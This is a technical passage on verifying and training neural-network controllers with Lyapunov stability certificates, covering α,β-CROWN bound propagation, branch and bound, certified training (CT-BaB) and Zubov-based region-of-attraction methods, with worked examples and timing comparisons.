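A smaller block leaves less room for this mismatch. From 0.5 to 0.6, the same calculation gives about −0.09, which proves the condition at every state in the block. Branch and bound exploits this by splitting each undecided block in half and bounding the halves. The original block takes seven bounds:

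| Block | Upper bound on F | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.298 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.013 | proved |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.142 | split |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.048 | proved |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | +0.045 | split |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | −0.061 | proved |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | −0.009 | proved |

The four proved blocks cover everything from 0.5 to 0.9, so the condition holds there.

### Linear bounds

α,β-CROWN needs fewer splits because it bounds F by linear functions of the state instead of by constants. In their tutorial on the verifier, Li and colleagues describe how it treats the whole condition as a computation graph, a chain of elementary operations. The state goes into the controller, and the state and the controller's output go into the dynamics. V then takes both the present state and the next one, and a last step combines the two values into F. The original equations can go into the graph directly,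 as long as the verifier has linear bounds for each operation in them. The pendulum's sine therefore needs no learned substitute, which the mixed-integer method of Dai and colleagues did need.

Additions and matrix multiplications are already linear. Every other operation needs a linear function above it and one below it, valid over the range of its inputs:

- A ReLU neuron is exact if its input y is always positive or always negative. If y ranges from ℓ below 0 to u above 0, the upper line is the chord u(y − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), and the lower line is αy for any slope α from 0 to 1.
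- A sine curve bends downwards between 0 and π, so its chord lies below it and its tangents lie above. Between −π and 0 the two swap places. If the range includes both parts, the verifier uses a suitable tangent on each side.
- For a product xy, with x between a and b and y between c and d, one lower bound is cx + ay − ac. It falls short of the true product by (x − a)(y − c), which is at most the product of the two widths.

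The verifier then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound on F, it replaces each intermediate quantity with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative. When only the state is left, this gives a linear function that lies above F on the whole block. To find the maximum of this function, the verifier sets each coordinate to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the lower end otherwise. According to Li and colleagues, the backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

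In the example, let z = x², so that F = −0.65z + 0.5z² + 0.25z³. On the block from 0.5 to 0.9, z lies between 0.25 and 0.81. The curves z² and z³ bend upwards there, so their chords lie above them:

z² ≤ 1.06z − 0.2025

z³ ≤ 0.921z − 0.215

Substituting both gives F ≤ 0.110z − 0.155. The coefficient of z is positive, so the next step uses the upper line for x², which is 1.4x − 0.45:

F ≤ 0.154x − 0.205

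The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.9, where it is about −0.066, so one linear bound proves the block that interval arithmetic had to split into four. Most of the positive and negative terms cancelled before a value was substituted for x.

The chords depend on the range of z, and in a deep network the verifier needs such a range for every neuron. It finds these ranges by running the same backward pass on the earlier parts of the graph. It can also tighten the final bound by tuning the free slopes, which are the α in its name.

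The β in the name comes from a different way of splitting. The verifier can take a ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative and treat the two signs as separate cases, instead of halving a block of states. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that this split alone may not tighten the bounds, because the bounds treat each neuron independently and lose the information about the sign. β-CROWN keeps that information by adding it to the bound with an adjustable weight β.

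### Search first, then bound, then split

Under Yang and colleagues' condition, a state in the box B passes if either V is at least ρ, or V falls fast enough and the next state stays in B. A block of states passes if the bounds prove that the same alternative holds for every state in it. If some states meet only the first alternative and others only the second, the bounds can't prove either one for the whole block, so the verifier splits it.

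Li and colleagues recommend starting with gradient search, the quickest test. If it finds no counterexample, the verifier computes one bound for the whole box. If that bound is too loose, the verifier begins branch and bound, splitting the box into smaller blocks and searching inside them for counterexamples.

Yarbrough and colleagues tested the verifier on two invalid candidates for V that their training loop had produced for a two-link robot arm. An early candidate broke the conditions in 545 of the pieces on which V is linear, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 2.6 seconds. A later candidate broke them in only one piece, and α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds to find a counterexample, even with gradient search switched on. The initial search evidently missed this violation and the later stages found it, so someone who had stopped after the initial search would have accepted an invalid certificate.

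The verifier can process tens of thousands of blocks at once on a graphics processor, but the number of blocks can still grow very quickly. Halving every axis of an eight-dimensional box four times would produce 2³², or about 4.3 billion, blocks, so the choice of which axis to split matters. The simplest rule splits the longest side. Another splits the axis with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound, because that axis contributes most to the bound's variation. Li and colleagues often prefer this second rule, though it doesn't always help.

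### Finding the largest provable ρ

Each run of the verifier tests one value of ρ. To find the largest value it can prove, Yang and colleagues start with an estimate from training. If the verifier proves that value, they multiply it by a fixed factor until a proof fails. Otherwise, they divide by the factor until a proof succeeds. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest proved value and the smallest failed one. This works because lowering ρ only removes states from the region, so a proof for one value covers all smaller values.

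Suppose training suggests ρ = 0.5 in the one-dimensional example and the factor is 2. The verifier proves 0.5 and refutes 1. The midpoints 0.75 and 0.875 succeed, 0.9375 and 0.906 fail, 0.891 succeeds and 0.898 fails. After eight runs, ρ = 0.891 has a proof, and the true limit is 0.897. (The printed algorithm returns the last midpoint it tried, which here would be the invalid 0.898. The proved value is the lower end of the final interval.)

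Verification gets harder as ρ approaches the limit. With ρ = 0.89, the region ends at x = 0.943 and the decrease condition fails beyond 0.947, so a block that crosses the region's edge must extend less than 0.004 past it to pass. With ρ = 0.897, that margin is 0.0002. In several dimensions, the verifier may have to use blocks this small all along the parts of the edge where V barely falls fast enough.

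The search also treats a timeout as a failure, so the final ρ is the largest value the verifier could prove in the time allowed, and a larger region may be valid. Li and colleagues' two-stage method avoids the repeated runs by adjusting the thresholds while the verifier is running.

### The states around the equilibrium

Splitting does not help at the equilibrium. On a block from 0 to b, the interval bound on F is 0.5b⁴ + 0.25b⁶, which is positive for every b > 0. If the verifier halves the block from 0 to 0.5, the outer half passes but the half that touches 0 does not, and the same happens at every later split. Tighter bounds cannot create a margin either, because F is exactly 0 at the equilibrium, and rounding could make even a perfect bound slightly positive. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, which tightens the bounds nearby but still leaves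 no margin at the equilibrium itself.

The usual solution is to leave a small neighbourhood of zero out of the proof, which weakens the guarantee. If the proof leaves out the states within 0.001 of zero, V still falls by at least 10 per cent per step until the state comes that close. The proof does not cover what happens after that, so Wu and colleagues needed a separate bound on the steps that start in the excluded box.

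Another option is to allow a tolerance. Sample code in the tutorial by Li and colleagues accepts F below 10⁻⁶ instead of 0, also with κ = 0.1. In the one-dimensional example, the interval bound meets this on the whole block from 0 to 0.03, so the splitting ends. What remains is

V(next x) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶

Repeating this step brings V down to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, so the state ends up within about 0.0032 of zero and stays there. In general, V settles at or below the tolerance divided by κ. How strict a tolerance is therefore depends on the scale of V. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is far stricter if V reaches 700 at the edge of the region than if it reaches 0.001.

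Tolerances also led to conflicting results in the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples to a slightly loosened version of a property, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the loosened one, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, only a counterexample to the original property can overturn another tool's proof.

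In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave a sublevel set of V out of the check instead of a box. They prove that V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and that no trajectory leaves the box being checked while V is at most c₂. Every trajectory that starts in that box with V at most c₂ therefore reaches the set where V is at most c₁ in finite time. It cannot leave that set again, because V would have to rise through values at which it provably falls. This still does not prove convergence to the equilibrium.

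For their cartpole, that set occupies 0.003 per cent of the region's volume, but in four dimensions a copy of the region shrunk to that volume would still be about 7 per cent as wide. Yarbrough and colleagues report that the two-stage method leaves out a radius of about 0.1 after rescaling, compared with 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ for two tools based on dReal and 10⁻⁶ for their own.

A separate argument for the neighbourhood of the equilibrium can restore the proof of full convergence, as factoring out x² did in the grid proof. From 0 to 0.9, a single interval bound on F/x² gives −0.08, which proves the condition at every state in the block except 0, where F = 0 is allowed. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) similarly divides the dynamics near the equilibrium by the leading power of the distance and bounds what remains. A solver checks the rest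 of the region, and the two proofs together show that every trajectory in the region converges. The paper runs the solver check with both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

### Times in discrete time

For the models that Yang and colleagues trained, the exact check took between half a minute and most of a working day:

| System | Dimensions | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s |
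| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 h |

The longer times are a strong reason to keep the verifier out of the training loop. For the lidar quadrotor, running the verifier in each of 20 training rounds would take more than a week.

Yang and colleagues also re-checked models trained with Wu and colleagues' code, which allows a comparison with the earlier mixed-integer verifier on the same networks:

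| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| PVTOL | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

On the pendulum, α,β-CROWN spent most of its time starting up, but on the larger systems it was 3.5 and 9 times as fast. Both PVTOL runs covered only the incomplete set of states in the original code, so their times can be compared, but neither run is a proof for the full box.

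### Why continuous time is harder

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), which requires the gradient of V. α,β-CROWN adds the operations that calculate this gradient to the computation graph, then bounds the longer graph in the same way. Li and colleagues had to add better bounds for some of these operations. For example, they derived linear bounds directly for the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh², which is a bell-shaped curve. The verifier could already bound tanh and squares separately, but chaining the two gave loose results.

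The products remain a problem because each multiplies a component of the gradient by a component of the velocity, and both vary across the block. If one varies over an interval of width 2 and the other over an interval of width 3, a linear bound on their product can be off by as much as 6 at some states. Each state variable adds one such product, and the errors can add up. Halving both intervals cuts the largest error in each product to a quarter, so splitting works, but in many dimensions it takes a very large number of blocks.

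Even so, α,β-CROWN is much faster than dReal, the usual solver for continuous-time certificates. These are example times from the two-stage method:

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s |
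| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | no result | 76,443 s |
| Planar quadrotor, invariance only | 6 | no result | 209,504 s |

With two state variables, α,β-CROWN was between 30 and 10,000 times as fast. But its own time rose from about 4 seconds with two state variables to 21 hours with four. For the planar quadrotor, it ran for 58 hours and proved only that V decreases in an extremely thin band just above V = 0.2. This means a trajectory that starts in the region where V ≤ 0.2 never leaves it, but does not show that the quadrotor settles at its target.

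Yang and colleagues needed only 1.1 hours to prove convergence for a planar quadrotor in discrete time, apart from the excluded neighbourhood. The gradient explains only part of the difference, because their V was also quadratic and their region was much smaller than the one from the two-stage method. For the PVTOL and ducted fan systems, which also have six state variables, Li and colleagues rely on gradient search alone, so the only evidence for some of the largest published regions is still that a search found no counterexample.

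### Verifiers in late 2026

Yarbrough and colleagues' Hyperlyve, from November 2026, avoids the difficult products by requiring V to be a ReLU network, whose gradient is constant on each of its linear pieces. On such a piece, ∇V · f is a fixed weighted sum of the components of f, and the verifier only has to bound the dynamics. Hyperlyve lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel on ordinary processors. For comparison, Yarbrough and colleagues gave the same valid functions V to α,β-CROWN and to Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, with a one-hour limit:

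| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 3 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link arm | 4 | timed out | timed out | 143 s |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 139.7 s | timed out | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 s | timed out | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic models | 7 to 10 | timed out | timed out | 3.2–3.3 s |

The robot arm is the most relevant of these because it has a neural controller, with four layers of 64 neurons. The epidemic models have no controller, and their functions V divide the box into only a few hundred pieces. One larger network, with eight inputs, has 6.4 million pieces, and Hyperlyve took almost 16 minutes just to list them. All three tools also had to work to within a millionth of the equilibrium, which may have been especially hard for verifiers that normally leave out a larger neighbourhood.

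Hyperlyve's conditions also differ from those for a stability region because they require V to fall throughout a given box but don't require trajectories to stay in it. Unless the box is known to be invariant, the proof supports only a sublevel set of V that fits inside the box.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tightens the bounds by using limits on second and third derivatives, whereas the grid method uses only a limit on the slope. Each block takes slightly longer to bound, but the search needs far fewer blocks.

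*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns linear bound propagation into a general solver for constrained optimisation problems. The solver has tighter bounds for products and trigonometric functions and can combine the bounds on several conditions. In the one-dimensional example with ρ = 0.88, neither alternative holds on the whole block from 0.9 to 1, since V is only 0.81 at one end and F is 0.1 at the other. The basic method therefore has to split the block. But a linear bound gives approximately F ≤ 0.872V − 0.772, and the right side is negative whenever V is below 0.88, so using both conditions together proves the block in one step.

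GEAR solved 421 of 505 standard optimisation problems within three minutes each, compared with 401 for Gurobi, the commercial solver that Dai and colleagues used. The 421 include 16 problems that none of the six solvers compared with GEAR could certify, all containing exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions. Trigonometric functions are common in the equations of motion of robots and aircraft, but these benchmarks do not measure how much faster GEAR would make a Lyapunov proof. Zhou and colleagues expect it to help most on highly nonlinear problems of low and moderate dimension, and most systems with certified neural controllers so far are of this kind.

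## Certified training with branch and bound: putting a sound but loose verifier into the loop

On large systems, the exact check is too slow to run in every round of training, but a single linear bound is about as quick to compute as a gradient. Training can therefore compute bounds at every step, provided it can use a verifier that often fails to prove true statements. Shi and colleagues built CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound) on this idea. They released a first version in November 2024 and published the final one in June 2026.

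The verifier in their loop accepts a block only if the certified upper bound on the violation is 0 or less, so unlike gradient search, it never misses a violation. But the bound is loose and can be positive on a valid block, so the verifier may report a violation that does not exist.

### False alarms on a valid network

Training on counterexamples corrects a network only at states where a condition fails. It does nothing about false alarms, because those states have no violation to reduce. Take a small network with two ReLU neurons that cancel each other:

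N(x) = w · max(0, x) − w · max(0, x) − 0.1

Suppose that N has to be at most 0 on the block from −1 to 1. N is −0.1 everywhere, whatever the weight w, so no search will ever find a counterexample. Linear bounds, however, treat the two neurons separately. For the first neuron, the chord gives max(0, x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. For the second, the best lower line is 0.5x. The terms in x cancel, which leaves the upper bound

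0.5w − 0.1

With w = 1 the bound is 0.4, and with w = 10 it is 4.9. Neither proves the block.

Splitting solves the problem if the cut falls at 0, because both neurons are then linear on each half and cancel exactly. If the neurons switch on at some other point, the verifier has to keep halving the block that contains it. For a block of width d, the bound can be as high as wd/4 − 0.1, so the block is sure to pass only when d is at most 0.4/w. If w is ten times larger, the block must be ten times narrower, which takes three or four more cuts in one dimension. In six dimensions, the neurons switch on along a five-dimensional surface, and covering it with blocks a tenth as wide takes 100,000 times as many blocks. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore need very different amounts of verification.

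A trained network is unlikely to contain an exact duplicate like this, but neurons that partly cancel have the same effect. Yang and colleagues' penalty on large weights would shrink w here, but it applies to every weight, whether or not that weight loosens a bound.

### Why bounds can be trained on

The bound 0.5w − 0.1 depends on w even though the network's output does not, so training can correct a false alarm. Gradient descent on the bound lowers w to 0.2, and the verifier then proves the whole block without any cuts.

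The same approach works for a full controller. Linear bound propagation consists of matrix multiplications, chords and other ordinary operations, so the final bound has a gradient with respect to the weights almost everywhere. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues call this a key practical advantage over solvers like dReal. Training on such bounds is called certified training.

Researchers developed certified training for image classifiers, where each bound must cover only small changes to one training image. A stability proof must cover the whole box B, and a single bound over such a large set is extremely loose, so CT-BaB splits the box during training. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) had already combined training with branch-and-bound verification for barrier functions. Shi and colleagues believe they are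 the first to train on certified bounds for the Lyapunov decrease condition.

### The loss

CT-BaB uses Yang and colleagues' stability condition and almost the same measure of violation. With F as before and H the distance by which the next state overshoots the box, it is

g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), max(0, F(x)) + H)

A state passes if g is 0 or less. The training set consists of sub-boxes that together cover B, instead of individual states. For each sub-box, let U be the certified upper bound on g and let P be the highest value of g that a gradient search finds there. The loss is

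average over sub-boxes of [max(0, U + ε) + λ · max(0, P + ε)] + region term

Shi and colleagues set both ε and λ to 10⁻⁴. To save time, they use interval arithmetic for the ranges of the hidden neurons and linear bounds for the rest of the calculation. The verifier used during training is therefore weaker than the one used afterward, which can also split the sub-boxes further.

The second term still uses gradient search, taking ten steps in each sub-box, each a quarter of the sub-box's size. Shi and colleagues include it because removing actual violations is easier than making a network provably free of them, so it should help training reach a mostly valid network sooner. But P can never exceed U, so the search term is positive only where the certified term is also positive, and it has a ten-thousandth of that term's weight. It probably has little effect on the networks, although Shi and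 colleagues report no experiment without it.

The region term keeps the region from shrinking to almost nothing. In each step, the program draws random states from the box and calculates the share with V below ρ, which is fixed at 1. If this share is below a target, the term penalises every drawn state at which V is above ρ − ε. (The printed formula adds ρ where it should subtract it, and would penalise all states.) The target is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tune for each system. It is between 60 and 90 per cent for systems with two state variables and 10 per cent for the others.

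This removes the need for candidate states from an LQR controller. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, the first version of the work, Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) report training every network from random weights, which is unusual. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, from November 2026, still trains on gradient counterexamples. It reports that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, so its controllers first learn to imitate LQR.

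### Splitting the box during training

Training starts from a uniform grid of between 12,000 and 58,000 sub-boxes, roughly one batch. After the first 100 steps, the program begins to split every sub-box whose bound is still positive into two halves, once per pass through the data. Minimizing the loss can lower a positive bound by changing the weights, and splitting can lower it by shrinking the sub-box. If a later change to the weights makes the bound on a proved sub-box positive again, the program splits that sub-box too.

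To choose which axis to cut, the program tries each one, adds up the losses of the two halves and keeps the cut with the lowest total. Suppose the network N above had a second input, which it ignored, ranging from −3 to 3. With w = 1, a rule that always cuts the longest side would cut the second input, leaving both halves with a bound of 0.4 and a total loss of about 0.8. Cutting the first input at 0 would bring the loss to zero. The longest side is an especially poor guide for a quadrotor, whose axes include distances in metres, angles in radians and speeds.

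In the first version, Shi and colleagues tested the splitting rule on the planar quadrotor with full state information. The fourth column of the table leaves out sub-boxes that provably lie outside the candidate region:

| Splitting rule | Final sub-boxes | Proved, all | Proved, possibly inside the region | Volume of candidate region | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis with the lowest loss | 34.1 million | 88.2% | 87.0% | 54.4 | passed |
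| Longest side | 20.5 million | 90.1% | 55.6% | 0.0095 | not passed |
| Fixed fine grid | 64.9 million | 99.95% | 38.3% | 0.08 | not passed |

The fixed grid has the highest share of proved sub-boxes but almost no region. Any sub-box outside the region passes automatically, so a method can raise the overall share by shrinking the region. The grid is also coarse despite its 64.9 million sub-boxes, with only about 20 intervals along each of the six axes. The adaptive rule makes most of its cuts where at least one state variable is close to its equilibrium value. V is relatively small there, which leaves little margin for a loose bound. Raising the weight of the region term did not make the two simpler rules work, because training then failed to converge and left many counterexamples that a search could find.

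### Reusing the sub-boxes in the final check

When training ends, some sub-boxes still have positive bounds, so α,β-CROWN has to finish the proof. By default it would start again from the whole box and probably split it differently. Shi and colleagues modified it to load the sub-boxes from training and continue from there.

Starting verification from the partition produced in training does not weaken the proof, because the verifier still has to prove the condition on every sub-box it loads. The only new requirement is that the loaded sub-boxes cover the whole box. They do if the program saves and loads the full set, since each split replaces a sub-box with two halves that cover it exactly.

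The table compares CT-BaB's final checks and certified regions with those of Yang and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the box that its region fills, calculated from the boxes Shi and colleagues list.

| System | Check, Yang | Check, CT-BaB | Check with reuse | Region, Yang | Region, CT-BaB | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 | 88% |
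| Pendulum, small torque | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 187 | 458 | 79% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.2 | 52% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 | 14.0 | 39% |
| Cartpole | none | 68 s | 2.7 s | none | 1.35 | 8.4% |
| PVTOL | none | 109 s | 16 s | none | 47.0 | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.0% |
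| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11% |

The planar quadrotor with full state information gives the best evidence that certified training makes networks easier to verify. Even without reuse, verification was about 27 times as fast as Yang and colleagues' and covered a region more than 16 times as large.

On the lidar quadrotor, the check succeeded in 0.8 hours with reuse but timed out after 12 hours when it started from the whole box. The region to be proved was 164 times as large as the old network's, so the timeout does not show that the new network was harder to verify.

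### How much was left to prove

At the end of training, the bounds proved between 94.0 and 99.9993 per cent of the sub-boxes, depending on the system, and every model in the table then passed the exact check. The 99.9993 figure, for the large-torque pendulum, must be slightly off, because a single unproved sub-box among its 68,686 would lower the share to 99.9985 per cent.

These shares are a poor guide to how much work remained. The lowest is for the lidar quadrotor, where 6 per cent of 20.4 million sub-boxes, or about 1.2 million, still had positive bounds. To prove them, α,β-CROWN had to examine 2.7 billion further blocks, more than 2,000 for each sub-box. The quadrotor with full state information needed about 120 for each sub-box, and the pendulum needed 12 in total.

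Sub-boxes outside the region also inflate the overall share of proved sub-boxes, as they did with the fixed grid. On the lidar quadrotor, the region fills so little of the box that most sub-boxes may lie outside it. Passing the exact check is therefore much stronger evidence than a high share.

### The size of the lidar region

The box for the lidar quadrotor's stacked state has full widths of 0.2, 0.4π, 0.4, 0.4π, 0.1, 0.2π, 0.2 and 0.2π along its eight axes, so its volume is about 0.000997. A region with a volume of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ fills about 0.11 per cent of the box, compared with 0.0007 per cent for Yang and colleagues' region.

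In eight dimensions, 164 times the volume corresponds to only 1.9 times the width. An ellipsoid with the volume of the new region could reach about 72 per cent of the way to every face of the box, compared with 38 per cent for the old one. This is a real improvement for someone deciding from which heights and speeds the controller may start, but it is much smaller than the factor of 164 suggests.

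The region is also far smaller than the training target of 10 per cent of the box. Both quadrotors and PVTOL missed this target by a factor of about ten or more, so the region term was still acting to enlarge the region when training ended. But the largest ellipsoid that fits inside an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6 per cent of it, so a quadratic V could have met the target only with a region cut off by the sides of the box.

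### Qualifications to the comparison

The two papers describe some of the systems differently. For the planar quadrotor with full state information, Shi and colleagues list a box that allows tilts of up to 180 degrees, while Yang and colleagues list 90. The lidar has four beams in one description and six in the other. Shi and colleagues explain that their networks follow Yang and colleagues' released code, which differs in minor ways from the printed paper, so the two sets of experiments may be more similar than the descriptions are.

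The clearest mismatch is for the pendulum with angle measurements. Shi and colleagues report a region of volume 6.26 for the earlier method, but the box that Yang and colleagues list for their main experiment has a volume of 2.49. Yang and colleagues also use the larger box from Shi and colleagues' list, with a volume of 23.4, but for a pendulum with about four times the torque. The factor of two on this system may therefore compare results from different setups.

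Shi and colleagues estimate the volumes by laying a grid over the box and multiplying the share of points inside the certified region by the volume of the box. Only about one grid point in 150,000 would fall inside Yang and colleagues' lidar region, so a grid with ten points per axis, or 100 million points in total, would have about 670 inside it. Which points near the edge fall inside could shift the estimate noticeably, but not by anything close to a factor of 164.

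The speed-ups also have several causes. Yang and colleagues' times are those they published in 2024. For the quadrotor with full state information, Shi and colleagues reported 11.5 minutes in the first version of CT-BaB and 144 seconds, before any reuse, in the published version. The region volume was 54.39 in both. Changes to the software, the hardware or the trained network between the two versions therefore account for almost a factor of five in the headline speed-up of 80.

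Training itself often takes longer, since the program has to bound millions of sub-boxes:

| System | Training, Yang | Training, CT-BaB | Training and check, Yang | Training and check, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, angle only | 7.3 min | 11.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Path tracking | 12.4 min | 3.3 min | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.5 h | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
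| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 7.5 min | 2.0 h | 9.02 h | 2.8 h |

Reuse moves part of the splitting work from the final check into training, so total time is the fairer comparison. Overall, CT-BaB is slower on two of the five systems but about three times as fast on the largest.

Each entry in these comparisons describes one model. When Li and colleagues later ran CT-BaB with five seeds per system, between 20 and 100 per cent of the runs succeeded, depending on the system.

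### What the larger region shows about gradient search

Yang and colleagues' smaller region reflects how much their method could train and then prove, so the 164-fold gain does not measure what gradient search had missed. Their region also passed an exact check, which means their search had left no violations in the part the verifier examined. A larger region of the same controller may have been valid but too slow to prove. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that slow verification limited the regions of earlier methods.

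The results for the quadrotor with full state information support this explanation, because the new network has a larger region and a faster check. But the explanation cannot account for the whole gain. On the small-torque pendulum, Yang and colleagues' check took only 25 seconds, so verification was hardly an obstacle, yet CT-BaB's region is about 2.4 times as large. Something else must have contributed there, perhaps the region term, which draws its states from the whole box instead of from a level set of an LQR solution. This term may also have helped on the quadrotors.

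The two methods also differ in their starting weights and in the length of training, by a factor of 16 on the lidar quadrotor. Removing the certified term from CT-BaB, giving the search term its full weight, and keeping everything else the same would show how much the bounds contribute, but Shi and colleagues do not report this experiment. Their results show that CT-BaB as a whole can produce larger certified regions. They also give good reason to think that a network may be needlessly hard to verify even when a search can find no counterexamples.

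The networks in these experiments are about as small as Yang and colleagues', and V is again quadratic in every system with four or more dimensions. Splitting the state space becomes less practical as dimensions are added, so Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the signs of neurons as well. They acknowledge that the exact check can still fail after certified training, in which case they would continue training and try again.

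## Two-stage training (2025): simulation, gradient search and proof applied to the same controllers

Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues train inside a box the designer fixes in advance, and no certified region can extend beyond it. In June 2025, Li and colleagues introduced a two-stage method that enlarges the box during training. It works in continuous time and begins with simulated trajectories instead of counterexamples. They also checked the same controllers by simulation, gradient search and proof, in increasing order of strength, so readers can see where the three agree.

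### Zubov's theorem

An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies a region inside the region of attraction but does not show how much larger the region of attraction is. Vladimir Zubov, whose book on Lyapunov's methods appeared in English in 1961, described a special Lyapunov function W whose values determine the whole region of attraction.

One way to build W is to add up the distance from the equilibrium over the entire trajectory that starts at x:

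J(x) = ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt, from t = 0 to infinity

J is finite if the trajectory converges fast enough and infinite if it never converges. The function W(x) = tanh(a · J(x)), with a positive constant a, maps these values to the range from 0 to 1, with W = 1 where J is infinite. The region of attraction is then the set where W is below 1.

As the state moves, the part of the integral that still lies ahead shrinks at the rate ‖x‖ᵖ. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so W changes at the rate

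∇W(x) · f(x, π(x)) = −a(1 − W(x)²)‖x‖ᵖ

This is Zubov's equation in the form that Li and colleagues use. The converse of the theorem also holds. Suppose a smooth function is 0 at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a set A, approaches 1 at the edge of A and satisfies the equation throughout A. Then A is the entire region of attraction.

The earlier one-dimensional system has a continuous counterpart, ẋ = −x + x³, for which the equation can be solved by hand. (Moving the state by half of this rate gives the earlier formula, 0.5x + 0.5x³.) With a = 1 and p = 2, the solution is

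W(x) = x²/(2 − x²)

W is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99, and it reaches 1 at x = 1, where the region of attraction ends. The set where W is at most 0.95 extends to |x| = 0.987, so it covers nearly the whole region. Every threshold below 1 is valid for Zubov's function, whereas with an ordinary V a designer has to find the largest valid threshold ρ.

### The first stage: simulated trajectories and a growing box

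When the controller is a neural network, the equation has no formula for a solution, and the solution changes whenever the controller does. Li and colleagues train a network V to approximate it. The network's last operation is a sigmoid, which keeps V strictly between 0 and 1. As in Yang and colleagues' method, the controller's formula keeps the target an equilibrium. The loss has five parts:

- the squared difference between the two sides of Zubov's equation
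- the squared difference between V and a value computed from a short simulation
- the average rate of change of V, which adjusts only the controller and so teaches it to make V fall faster
- a penalty if V is not close to 1 on the edge of a box twice as wide as the training box
- a penalty if V is too large at the equilibrium

Computing J in full would mean simulating every trajectory until it converges. The second part of the loss avoids this by splitting the integral at a time T:

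W(x) = tanh(a · [integral from 0 to T] + artanh W(x(T)))

The simulation supplies the integral up to T, and the current network estimates the rest. (The printed loss puts the artanh term outside the tanh, which does not match this formula.) Li and colleagues found that the simulation-based term helps even when T is a hundredth of a second. They also recommend a fairly low weight for the first part, which enforces Zubov's equation, because they suspect the loss is hard to minimise when that part dominates.

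Training needs states from both sides of the current region's edge. If all of them lie outside, the region may collapse towards the equilibrium, and if all of them lie inside, nothing drives it to grow. Random draws from the box rarely land inside when there are many state variables. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient search to choose the training states. One search moves random states until V is at most c, and another moves them towards V = 1. They usually set c to 0.95 but, according to the published version, lower it to about 0.9 in higher dimensions, where the network fits Zubov's equation less well.

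The box starts small. At regular intervals, the program simulates trajectories from inside the current region, keeps those that converge, and expands the box to include the farthest states they visit, plus a margin. For the cartpole, the half-widths grew from 0.4 on every axis to between 3.6 and 13.2. The planar quadrotor's final box allows angular velocities of up to 88.8 radians (about 14 full turns) per second.

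### The second stage: removing counterexamples

By the end of the first stage, almost every trajectory that starts with V at most c converges. But V may still rise along some of these trajectories, so it does not yet certify anything. The second stage uses the unclipped gradient search described earlier to find states where V rises, looking only where V is between an inner threshold c₁ and an outer threshold c₂. The inner threshold is necessary because a sigmoid never reaches 0, so V cannot meet the usual conditions at the equilibrium. Li and colleagues typically set c₁ about 0.001 above V's value at the equilibrium.

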